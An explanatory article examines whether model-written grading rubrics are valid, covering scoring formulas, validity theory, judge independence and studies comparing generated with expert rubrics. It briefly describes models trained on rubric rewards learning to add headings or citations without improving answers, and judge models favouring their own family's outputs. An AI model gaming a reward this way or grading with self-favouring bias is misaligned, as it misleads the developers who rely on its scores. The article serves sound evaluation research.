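# Are Model-Written Grading Rubrics Correct? Checking Generated Criteria Against Independent Judgment

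## What is a model-written rubric, and how does it produce a score?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exams consistently. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, borrowed the idea from teachers because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether advice to a patient was sound. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places the first move from single overall scores to explicit criteria in the years up to 2023.

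A rubric is a set of criteria, often weighted, for grading responses to a task. Each criterion is one checkable statement that a response either meets or fails. A rubric written by qualified people is called an expert rubric, and one written by a language model is called a generated rubric. Whether a generated rubric contains the right criteria is a separate question from whether the grader applies them correctly.

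### From a question to a score

Rubric grading involves three roles. The generator writes the rubric, the model under test writes a response, and the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. One model can fill two of these roles. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), for example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the criteria and judged the responses.

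One example in *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) is a question from a woman who is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit and wants to know what to do if there are complications. Dhole and Agichtein prompted the generator, Qwen3-14B, to act as a physician and write criteria for grading a reply. They asked for positive criteria (things a good response should do) and negative ones (things it must avoid), with whole-number points that roughly reflect importance. In one version, the prompt also included rubrics for similar questions, and the generator wrote twelve criteria. The table shows five of them, slightly shortened, with the verdicts a judge should return for an invented response that gives mostly good advice but suggests waiting to see whether signs of distress pass.

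| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling for emergency help immediately if complications arise | +10 | met | +10 |
| Identifies danger signs that require urgent transfer | +9 | met | +9 |
| Gives clear steps for managing complications while awaiting transfer | +8 | met | +8 |
| Gives practical advice on preparing for transport | +7 | not met | 0 |
| Recommends delaying transfer or plays down the urgency | −10 | met | −10 |

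"Met" on the last line is bad news: it means the response committed the fault. The score is the sum of the points for all the met criteria, divided by the sum of the positive points:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge decides the response meets it and 0 if not. The invented response gets (10 + 9 + 8 − 10) / (10 + 9 + 8 + 7) = 17/34, or 0.50. Without the wait-and-see advice, it would get 27/34, about 0.79.

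A response that only recommended delay would get −10/34. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, limits scores to between 0 and 1, so this response would get 0. If a rubric has only negative criteria, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault. The framework sends the judge one criterion at a time, so its verdict on one is less likely to affect its verdict on another. It also allows a third verdict, "cannot assess".

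Deciding how many points each criterion is worth also requires judgment. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, a weight of 8 to 10 marks a criterion the response must meet to address the request, and a weight of −8 to −10 marks an error severe enough to make the response invalid, harmful or unethical.

A rubric can account for faults without using negative points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) phrase each pitfall as something the response avoids and give it a positive weight, so a response that avoids it earns the points. Either convention works, but a criterion that combines "avoids" wording with negative points penalises responses for avoiding the fault.

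### HealthBench, the most common expert reference

The labour question comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Several studies of generated rubrics use HealthBench as their expert standard. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them written by models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 60 countries were involved.

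Points run from −10 to 10. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: +7 for a response that says antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and −8 for one that recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria they worked with described content to avoid.

Most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation, like the antibiotics example, which names a fact that matters for one question. Another 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many conversations and describe general conduct, such as referring an emergency appropriately or hedging when the evidence is uncertain.

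The consensus criteria are also the ones with published data on how physicians apply them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, all on the 34 consensus criteria rather than on criteria written for a single conversation. Each verdict records whether a response met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric.

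### Why developers generate rubrics

Expert rubrics are expensive. For each of the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing. The work cost about RMB 1.6 million, including the cases and reference answers as well as the rubrics. Chen and colleagues cite this cost as the direct motive for automation. A model can write far more rubrics than a panel of physicians could. The generator in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* produced them for 130,000 instructions.

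Developers use rubrics for benchmarks, for checks on products already in use, and as a reward signal for training models to produce higher-scoring responses. In one product check in September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the search results. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Physicians had already written rubrics for those questions, but new questions from users don't come with rubrics, so a company that wanted to run the same check on live traffic would probably have to generate them.

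### What goes into the generator

A generator can draw only on its training and on what the developer puts in its prompt. Each kind of input is useful, but most can also add something to the rubric that doesn't belong there.

The simplest input is the task prompt alone. The generator turns the stated requirements into criteria and adds others based on its training. No particular answer can bias these criteria, but they often lack substance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* warns that they may just repeat the instruction. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem they call rubric drift, where the criteria become generic, made up, or disconnected from the responses models actually write.

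One remedy is to show the generator contrasting responses. For the 130,000 checklists, four small models first answered each instruction with varying quality, and the generator then listed the ways a response could fail. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists 56% of the time and the prompt-only ones 38% of the time. It is less clear whether this method improves coverage. The researchers rated the contrast-based checklists as more comprehensive (82.0 against 74.0), but GPT-4o, which rated checklists for all 500 instructions in the same test set, rated the prompt-only ones higher (69.2 against 64.8).

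Contrast can also make an incidental difference look like a requirement. *C2* (2026) trains a generator on contrasting rubrics, and its blind error analysis found that the generator sometimes added requirements beyond the prompt to sharpen the distinction between responses. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which number is prime. The good answer reasons in two steps, and the bad one is the same answer with the reasoning deleted. A criterion that requires both steps separates the two answers perfectly, but it is unnecessary because a one-step justification (29 is the only option not divisible by 3) is just as good.

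A reference answer supplies subject knowledge that the model writing the rubric may lack. Gunjal and colleagues gave reference answers to GPT-4o and o3-mini, which wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They note that the rubric's quality then depends on the reference's.

Even a correct reference can mislead, because a task may have several good answers. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model compared a response with an expert's answer and another turned the differences into new criteria. The new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements, which risks penalising valid alternatives. To guard against errors in the reference, the generator prompt in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs the generator to verify the reference's conclusions before repeating them, and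 to check the reasoning instead where a claim is debatable.

Preference data shows the generator which of two responses people liked better. The prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) labels one response as preferred and the other as rejected, and asks for two to six criteria that the preferred response satisfies more fully. *CDRRM* (2026) adds a filter that keeps a rubric only if a model using it picks the preferred response from the same pair. This ties the criteria to human judgments, including people's taste for length or tidy formatting. A rubric that passes such a filter will agree with the labels that selected it, so this agreement doesn't show that the rubric is good. Testing it requires held-out judgments, meaning human verdicts that played no part in writing or selecting the criteria.

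Finally, the developer can retrieve rubrics for similar tasks, as Dhole and Agichtein did for the labour question. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) does this twice, first to draft a rubric from similar past questions and then to refine each draft criterion against similar past criteria. Retrieved rubrics show the generator how specific a criterion should be and what experts in the field tend to check. The generator can also copy requirements that made sense only for the earlier question.

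### From TICK to RubricHub

TICK (Cook et al., 2024), an early example of the prompt-only method, uses a model to convert an instruction into a list of yes/no questions. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements ten such methods, computes TICK's score as the pass rate, the share of questions answered yes, with no weights and no reference answer. In 2025, researchers added importance weights to the checklists and began using them as training rewards, both in the 130,000-instruction dataset and in the work of Gunjal and colleagues. RubricHub, which followed in January 2026, contains about 110,000 questions and rubrics in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat.

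Li and colleagues built RubricHub in three stages:

1. A generator receives the question, a reference response and a set of principles for good rubrics (for instance, that each criterion should assess one thing only), and writes a candidate rubric.
2. Several different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do this in parallel, because each has blind spots. A model then merges the candidates into one base rubric, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
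3. A model examines two responses that scored highly and adds criteria for whatever lifts them from excellent to exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a check on speed in a particular edge case.

The medical and writing rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria each, although the principles recommend 3 to 25. In the third stage, the early rubrics help to select the two responses that supply new criteria, so a mistake in the early rubrics can lead to further mistakes in the final one. This stage also risks turning one good answer's incidental features into rules for every answer, a risk that *Rubricon* documents.

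Li and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on 940 criteria and found substantial agreement once the judge model had about 30 billion parameters (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74). But the people judged only whether responses met the criteria, so the result supports the model's verdicts without showing whether the criteria were right.

### Correct verdicts, wrong grade

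That gap matters because a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the wrong grade. Dhole and Agichtein also ran the generator on the labour question with no retrieved rubrics, and it wrote ten criteria. Five have positive points totalling 17, and five have negative points totalling −17. Each of the negative criteria describes something evidently meant as a strength. One, for example, takes 5 points from a response that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". A response that meets all ten criteria scores (17 − 17)/17, which is zero. If it also suggested home remedies, it would avoid that deduction and its score would rise by 5/17, or about 0.29.

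This probably happened in other rubrics too. On 300 HealthBench questions, Dhole and Agichtein found that prompt-only rubrics gave physician-written responses an average score of −0.035, while expert rubrics gave the same responses 0.366. Frequent sign errors would produce that pattern, though other faults could contribute. Retrieval did not fully fix the problem, since the twelve-criterion rubric behind the table above also deducts 10 points from a response that avoids unsafe or unproven interventions.

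A sign error is easy to spot, but *RubricBench* (2026) describes a subtler error in a rubric for a coding request that could not be fulfilled. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge this. The generated rubric was an ordinary implementation checklist, with items such as using specific libraries, so a correct refusal lost points for "missing code" while a made-up solution gained them. The judge applied the generated rubric correctly, since the refusal contained no code.

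## What does it mean for a grading criterion to be correct?

Whether a correct refusal deserves a low grade depends on what the grade is meant to measure. The same implementation checklist is correct for a grade that measures how much working code a response contains, but wrong for one that measures how well the response served the person who asked.

In educational testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports such a claim. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean and how people act on them, rather than of the test. Cronbach and Meehl had made a similar point in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The testing profession's official standards, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), also tie validity to a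 proposed interpretation and use. A rubric for the labour question might therefore be valid for comparing two chatbots and much less valid for deciding whether either is safe to offer to patients. Messick also calls validity "a matter of degree" in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), so a rubric is "correct" if it is good enough for a stated purpose.

A rubric's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, such as the clinical soundness of advice. Rao and Callison-Burch list three questions about validity that carry over to rubrics. Content validity is about whether the criteria cover the intended domain. Criterion validity is about whether scores correlate with an outside measure, which psychologists confusingly also call a "criterion". Construct validity is about whether scores behave as theory predicts, such as falling when someone adds a dangerous error to a response.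 Messick treats all three as evidence for one overall judgment about what the scores mean.

### Missing and spurious criteria

Messick describes two main threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out something important, as when a rubric is missing a criterion. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a rubric includes a spurious criterion. Messick holds that every assessment has some of both. The coding checklist had both, since it had no criterion for recognising that the request was impossible and it required specific libraries.

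Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. The criterion that required two reasoning steps for the prime number question makes the task needlessly hard, because a good one-step answer loses points. A criterion that gives points for section headings makes a task needlessly easy, because a poor answer can earn those points. The second kind is especially worrying in training, because a model can learn to earn more reward by adding headings without improving the answer.

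Whether a criterion is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and Messick admits that irrelevance is often contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted both the skill and the knowledge as parts of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Similarly, "uses plain language" belongs in a rubric for advice to a woman in labour but not in one for medical knowledge. A generator that sees only the task prompt has to guess which construct the developer intended. Some disputes about whether a generated criterion belongs are probably about the construct.

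### Four levels of error

A rubric can go wrong in a single criterion, in the set of criteria as a whole, in the weights, or in how it combines the criteria into a score. *RubricBench* mentions a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't ask for them. The errors below are invented examples based on that request.

| Level | Error | Result |
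|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Includes at least ten stops" | A gentle tour with six stops loses points |
| Set | Sound criteria on landmarks, timing and food, but none on rest breaks | An exhausting tour can get full marks |
| Weights | 10 points for restaurant tips and 2 for step-free access | Good lunches make up for steep stairs |
| Score | Sensible weights, simply added up | A tour that some participants can't walk scores 0.875 |

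For the last row, suppose that step-free access and rest breaks earn 5 points each and ten smaller details earn 3 points each, for a total of 40. Access outweighs each detail, as it should, but the details together are worth 30 points, so a response that fails only on access still gets 35/40.

A check at one of these levels can miss an error at another. A reviewer who approves criteria one at a time may not notice that an important one is missing. Changing the weights won't always fix the score, because a total still lets strength in some areas offset weakness in others. Messick makes this point about skills in a placement test for algebra students. One alternative is to require a minimum in each prerequisite skill. For the walking tour, the developer could cap the score of any response with an inaccessible route.

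Adding up points also ignores dependencies between criteria, a problem that Chen and colleagues discuss in their survey. A clear explanation of a bug fix, for example, deserves little credit if the fix doesn't work.

Errors in the weights and the score may be common even in expert rubrics. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 of them, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. For each task, GPT-5.5 played a panel of five experts and labelled every criterion as essential or not, the kind of vote that Lawshe's content validity ratio summarises. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the heavier weights tended to go to criteria the panel considered less essential. Because one model played all five experts, this shows that the model and the human rubric writers disagreed about importance,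 but not that the writers were wrong.

The result on scores depends less on the panel. A response that failed only the essential criterion worth the fewest points kept 95% of the score on average. In a long rubric, almost any single criterion carries a small share of the points.

### Why reliability is not validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading gives the same result, whether by the same judge or a different one. A rubric needs some reliability to be valid, because random scores don't measure anything. But a reliable rubric can still be invalid. The labour-question rubric with the reversed signs could give a perfect response a score of zero every time. Messick defines construct-irrelevant variance as *reliable* variance, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove it.

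In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times, and all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of 510 items. That is very high reliability, but the judge would presumably be just as consistent if the criteria were irrelevant.

Writing the rubric again is a harder test. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three rubrics for each coding task from the same prompts. On average, the three sets of rubrics had similar lengths and divided weight between broad areas in nearly the same way. A judge then graded 400 code changes five times with each rubric. Repeated grading with one rubric gave a standard deviation of 0.0200, while switching between rubrics gave 0.0814, about four times as much. When three rubrics give the same code change three different scores, at most one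 score can be right, and regrading with a single rubric would not reveal the problem.

Agreement between different judges has a similar weakness. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that scores from different evaluator models correlated at about 0.24 on average when each model wrote its own rubric, and about 0.62 when all of them used a fully standardised one. Part of that increase is expected, because a shared rubric is meant to make judges agree more. But a shared rubric with poor criteria could also raise agreement, as long as the judges followed it.

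*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared reusable rubrics from several methods on agreement between judges and on preference accuracy. Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs on which a judge using the rubric picks the response that people preferred. The rubrics with the lowest agreement (0.319 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) had the highest preference accuracy, 68.7%. Those with the highest agreement (0.582) had nearly the same accuracy, 68.2%. Agreement was a poor guide to which rubrics matched people's preferences, though disagreement didn't make rubrics better.

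High consistency can even be a warning sign. Cronbach and Meehl note that it may lower validity when the theory doesn't call for the items to agree. Twelve criteria that all reward thoroughness would be highly consistent but would measure nothing else. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, flags any dimension on which an evaluator always gives the same score, since a constant score carries no information. It also cautions against treating every disagreement between human reviewers as a flaw in the rubric, because experts may hold different views.

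### The R2-Write check

A study meant to validate a rubric can easily validate the judge instead. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise their own writing, using rubrics from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For their "Rubrics Quality Validation", they sampled 100 cases, half creative writing and half reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 graded a response in each case. Three human experts then decided whether they agreed with both the score and the main reasons each judge gave. The average agreement was 90.3%.

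Like the human check on RubricHub, this supports the judges' verdicts much more than the choice of criteria. Suppose a rubric for a short story checks the setting, the length and the twist, but not the quality of the dialogue. A judge could be right about all three, and an expert could agree with the evaluation, even though the story is lifeless. An expert who thought the rubric was badly wrong might have rejected the score, so the result is some evidence about the criteria. It's hard to say how much, because nobody asked the experts about the criteria separately.

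A small change to the study would have tested the criteria more directly. The experts could have listed what mattered in each task before seeing the rubric, or ranked several responses without it. The researchers could then have compared the rubric with those lists or rankings.

### Four standards of correctness

Researchers can check a grading criterion against at least four standards: what the instruction requires, what experts call essential, what people prefer, and what predicts a real outcome.

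The instruction is the easiest standard to apply, because anyone can check whether a criterion follows from it. *RubricBench* uses this standard for its human rubrics and includes implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on the walking tour. Deciding what an instruction implies takes judgment, though, and following an instruction exactly can be unsafe or impossible.

Experts can supply requirements the user didn't know to ask for. Messick describes professional judgment as the traditional way to decide whether test content is relevant and representative. But experts can disagree with one another, and graders may change their criteria as they read outputs.

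Preferences are easier to collect and capture qualities that are hard to put into words. But people can prefer a response for the wrong reasons, especially if they can't check its facts. Roy and colleagues exclude safety floors and hard policy constraints from their method because such rules should override preferences.

A real outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or a customer's problem went away, comes closest to what the developer cares about. But outcomes are often slow or impossible to observe, and something can predict an outcome without being part of the construct. Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading. The reading requirement is useful if the aim is only to predict performance in a role that needs both skills, but it is a flaw if the aim is to measure knowledge.

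The rubric criterion "cites a source" might predict that an answer is accurate, but a model trained on it could learn to add citations to inaccurate answers. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

The four standards can conflict even on a simple request. Roy and colleagues describe a fluent response that gives a made-up 60-day return window when a shop's policy allows only 30 days for electronics. Suppose a customer bought headphones there 45 days ago and asks a chatbot, "Can I still return these? Just yes or no." The chatbot might reply with a bare "No", a "No" that explains the 30-day limit and says where to take faulty goods, or a friendly "Yes" based on the made-up 60-day window.

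| Standard | Likely favourite | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The bare "No" | It is correct and in the requested form |
| Expert judgment | The "No" with an explanation | A customer-service expert may consider the policy and the advice on faults essential |
| Preference | The friendly "Yes" | A rater who doesn't know the policy may like it best |
| Outcome: avoiding a wasted trip | Either "No" | Both stop the customer from making the trip |

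The criterion "explains the return policy" is therefore essential by one standard, a violation of the request by another, and unnecessary by a third. A study that reports generated criteria as "correct" needs to specify which standard it used. Some studies, such as *Rubricon*, use more than one. *Rubricon* compares the scores from generated and expert rubrics on four benchmarks, and separately tests generated rubrics against human preferences on the 1,147 response pairs in *RubricBench*.

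None of these standards is automatically better than the rubric being tested. Cronbach and Meehl consider a test of "compulsive rigidity" checked against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist may have based a rating on as little as seeing a patient straighten a desk blotter, and that behavior is no better a sample of the trait than the test is. If two measures of the same construct disagree, either measure could be wrong, or the construct could be poorly defined.

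A measure can also become more reliable than the standard first used to justify it. People initially trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and later trusted them over touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. A generated rubric could in principle improve on an expert's rubric similarly, but a difference between the two isn't enough to show that the generated one is better.

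### What makes a judgment independent

Whichever standard researchers choose, comparing a rubric with a separate judgment is informative only if the two are independent. They must have different authors and not rely on the same model, and the rubric must be written without access to the responses or labels used for testing.

A reference and a generated rubric have different authors if the people who wrote the reference didn't write, edit or approve the generated rubric. If experts start from a model's draft, they may keep its wording and overlook the same omissions. Rubric recall, the share of expert criteria that at least one generated criterion matches, would then be too high. The unmatched rate, the share of generated criteria that match no expert criterion, would be too low. For *RubricBench*, two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria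 on which they agreed. This keeps one person's quirks out of the reference, but it also drops any valid requirement that only one annotator noticed.

Using the same model or model family for more than one role can distort a test. A model that writes both the rubric and the responses may write criteria that reward what it tends to include anyway, which inflates its own scores. A model that judges responses from its own family may favour them whatever the criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Judges' preference for their own answers was almost as large with a rubric (1.22 positions) as without one (1.26). *MERCI Cards* therefore recommends a judge from a different family that is at least as capable as the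 model it grades.

Using the same model to write and check a rubric also inflates agreement, though less obviously, because the checker is likely to miss what the writer missed. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but diverge across models, so several matching rubrics from one model are little more evidence of correctness than a single rubric. The same applies to agreement among the five simulated experts on Aich and colleagues' panel. In their tests with deliberately damaged rubrics, however, a Claude model introduced the damage and GPT-5.5 scored the result, so neither model scored its own edits.

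The author of a rubric also shouldn't see the responses that will test it. Otherwise the criteria can pick out whatever happens to distinguish those responses, as in the prime number example, which inflates preference accuracy on those pairs. The annotators for *RubricBench* worked from the instruction alone for this reason. Rubric authors can still learn from a separate set of responses, since some failures are hard to anticipate without reading real outputs.

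Labels used to test a rubric must also be kept separate from those used to generate it. For each test example, *Support Vector Rubrics* withheld both the human rubrics and the preference labels from the baseline generator. Methods that learn from preferences do need labels, so Roy and colleagues used 1,000 pairs to derive each rubric and a separate 3,000 to test it. Reusing the same pairs would have inflated preference accuracy. The same risk arises each time developers revise a rubric in response to its test results. The revised rubric then needs new test data, as Cronbach and Meehl required for a test with a new scoring method.

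## How closely do generated rubrics resemble the ones experts write?

Researchers can compare a generated rubric with an independent expert rubric by matching their criteria, or by grading the same responses with both and checking whether the scores agree. Most studies find a partial resemblance, but the figures vary widely, partly because studies measure resemblance differently.

### How criterion matching works

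Researchers first split the generated and expert rubrics into single criteria. A matcher, usually a language model, then compares each generated criterion with the full list of expert criteria and decides which, if any, state the same requirement.

Suppose an expert writes five criteria for the walking tour for elderly people. The tour should include rest breaks, suit people with limited mobility, cover a short distance, pass public toilets and offer a way to finish early. A generator writes eight criteria for the same request:

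| Generated criterion | Matching expert criterion |
|---|---|
| Schedules rest breaks | Rest breaks |
| Points out benches and cafés | Rest breaks |
| Avoids stairs | Limited mobility |
| Gives opening hours for each attraction | None |
| Names at least ten stops | None |
| Includes a historical fact about each stop | None |
| Recommends a restaurant for lunch | None |
| Uses a heading for each stop | None |

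The generated rubric covers two of the expert's five criteria, so its rubric recall is 2/5, or 0.40. Five of the eight generated criteria match no expert criterion, so the unmatched rate is 5/8, or 0.625. The other three match, but two of them cover the same expert criterion, so researchers have to count matched expert criteria and matched generated criteria separately.

Many papers combine the two figures into an F1 score. They treat 1 minus the unmatched rate as precision (0.375 here) and take the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

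$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 0.40}{0.375 + 0.40} \approx 0.39$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A generator that lists a hundred criteria might cover everything the expert wrote but still have a low F1 because of its low precision.

Matching generated criteria to expert ones usually ignores the points assigned to each. "Schedules rest breaks" would match the expert's criterion even if the generator gave it −5 points, so the labour-question rubric with the reversed signs could score quite well.

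### The RubricBench results

*RubricBench* takes its 1,147 response pairs from existing preference datasets and includes only difficult ones. Each pair meets at least one of three conditions: the instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated; the rejected response looked better on the surface, for instance by being at least 1.5 times as long; or the reasoning contained errors that a correct final answer could hide. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, and coding and science each make up about 24%. The rest test instruction following and safety.

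For each instruction, two of nine annotators wrote criteria for the human rubric. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and removed anything subjective, ambiguous or non-essential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

The matcher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, counted a generated criterion as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as the human-written one. For example, "Is the explanation detailed?" does not match "Does it mention concept X?", and two partial overlaps don't add up to a match. The table shows the results for five methods of generating rubrics.

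| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Unmatched rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 |

Even the best method missed nearly half of the human criteria. *RubricBench* attributes CheckEval's lead in recall to the broad, human-written criteria it starts from. RocketEval has the same F1 as CheckEval, but about a third as many criteria and much lower recall. A developer who worries about omissions would prefer CheckEval, while one who worries about rewarding irrelevant things might prefer RocketEval.

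The unmatched rates are high partly because the human rubrics are short by design. If a generator writes 15 criteria and each of the five human criteria matches a different one, recall is perfect, but ten generated criteria match nothing, an unmatched rate of 67%. The senior reviewer also removed non-essential criteria from the reference, so a useful but optional generated criterion had nothing to match.

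Low recall is harder to dismiss. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that guesses a rate of 3% scores well. In another example, a user requests sexualised writing about a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated one requires the details the user requested. In both cases, as with the impossible coding request, the generated rubric lacks criteria about whether to carry out the request as written. *RubricBench* chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

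The matcher also makes mistakes. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, agreed with its decisions 85% of the time, and human annotators who checked 200 generated criteria agreed 79% of the time. Across the five methods, about 71% of generated criteria matched nothing, so a matcher that always answered "no match" would score about 71% on a sample with the same mix, only about 8 points below the 79% agreement with annotators.

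### Rigidity and necessity

*RubricBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 732 generated criteria and 574 human-written ones on two scales from 1 to 5. Necessity measures how essential a criterion is to what the user wanted, and a 1 means the criterion is irrelevant or made up. Rigidity measures how tightly a criterion restricts the response, and a 5 means it demands something like an exact word count or phrase.

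| | Human criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average necessity | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Lowest necessity rating (1) | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Average rigidity | 3.26 | 3.39 |
| Highest rigidity rating (5) | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Very rigid but not very necessary | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation between rigidity and necessity | 0.306 | 0.133 |

The generators insisted on unnecessary things, such as a particular software library, more often than the human annotators, who tended to be strict about things that mattered. But the averages are close, and most generated criteria did not get the lowest rating for necessity. If about 71% of generated criteria match no human-written criterion and only about 18% are irrelevant, many of the unmatched ones must be at least somewhat relevant to the request.

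The ratings all come from one model, Haiku. It also gave the lowest necessity rating to a tenth of the human criteria, which a senior reviewer had approved as essential. Either the reviewer approved some poor criteria or Haiku misjudged good ones, so comparing the ratings of the human and generated criteria is more useful than looking at either percentage alone.

### RubricRAG and the difference between similar words and similar scores

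Dhole and Agichtein tested whether generated rubrics become more like physicians' rubrics when the generator has better information. They used Qwen3-14B throughout and changed how they prompted or trained it:

- In the zero-shot version, the model saw only the conversation and the instructions for writing a rubric.
- In the few-shot version, the prompt also included 20 randomly chosen questions with their physician-written rubrics.
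- In the retrieval version, which they call RubricRAG, the 20 examples were the questions most similar to the new one. They ran this both with and without letting the model write out its reasoning first.
- In the fine-tuned version, they trained the model to reproduce physicians' rubrics word by word.
- In the reinforcement learning version, the model earned rewards for valid formatting, similarity to the physicians' rubric, variety among its criteria, and typical length.

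Dhole and Agichtein measured how similar generated criteria are to physicians' criteria, rather than deciding whether each pair matches. They scored each generated criterion by its similarity to the closest physician criterion, and each physician criterion by its similarity to the closest generated one. They then averaged each set of scores and combined the two averages as in F1. They measured similarity both by shared words and by a small model's rating, from 0 to 9, of how close the criteria were in meaning.

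They also calculated the score correlation, the correlation between the scores that two rubrics give to the same responses. For each of 300 HealthBench questions, a judge graded one physician-written response with the generated rubric and with the physicians' rubric. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings of the 300 responses. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

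| Method | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Similarity of meaning | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Few-shot | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Retrieval with reasoning | 0.304 | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| Retrieval without reasoning | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Retrieval without reasoning did best on all three measures. But a correlation of 0.545 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Some responses that scored well on the physicians' rubric scored poorly on the generated one.

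The physicians wrote 14 criteria for the labour question. Several name specific actions, such as raising the woman's hips if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby, or massaging her uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. Others deduct 10 points for dangerous or useless advice, such as telling her to perform a manoeuvre that nobody can do on herself while giving birth. The zero-shot rubric has general criteria about danger signs and emergency transfer. The retrieval rubric has more practical criteria on monitoring, hydration and preparing for transport. But neither mentions the cord or uterine massage, each worth 7 points in the physicians' rubric.

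Over the whole set, retrieval reduced the share of physician criteria with no reasonably similar generated criterion from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria with no reasonably similar physician criterion from 56% to 42%. It also increased repetition. The retrieval rubric for the labour question gives 10 points for advising an emergency transfer and 10 more for urging rapid escalation, and it deducts 10 for failing to emphasise a transfer. Dhole and Agichtein treat the repetition as a flaw, but the physicians' rubric repeats itself in much the same way, with five of its 14 criteria about getting help or reaching a better-equipped facility.

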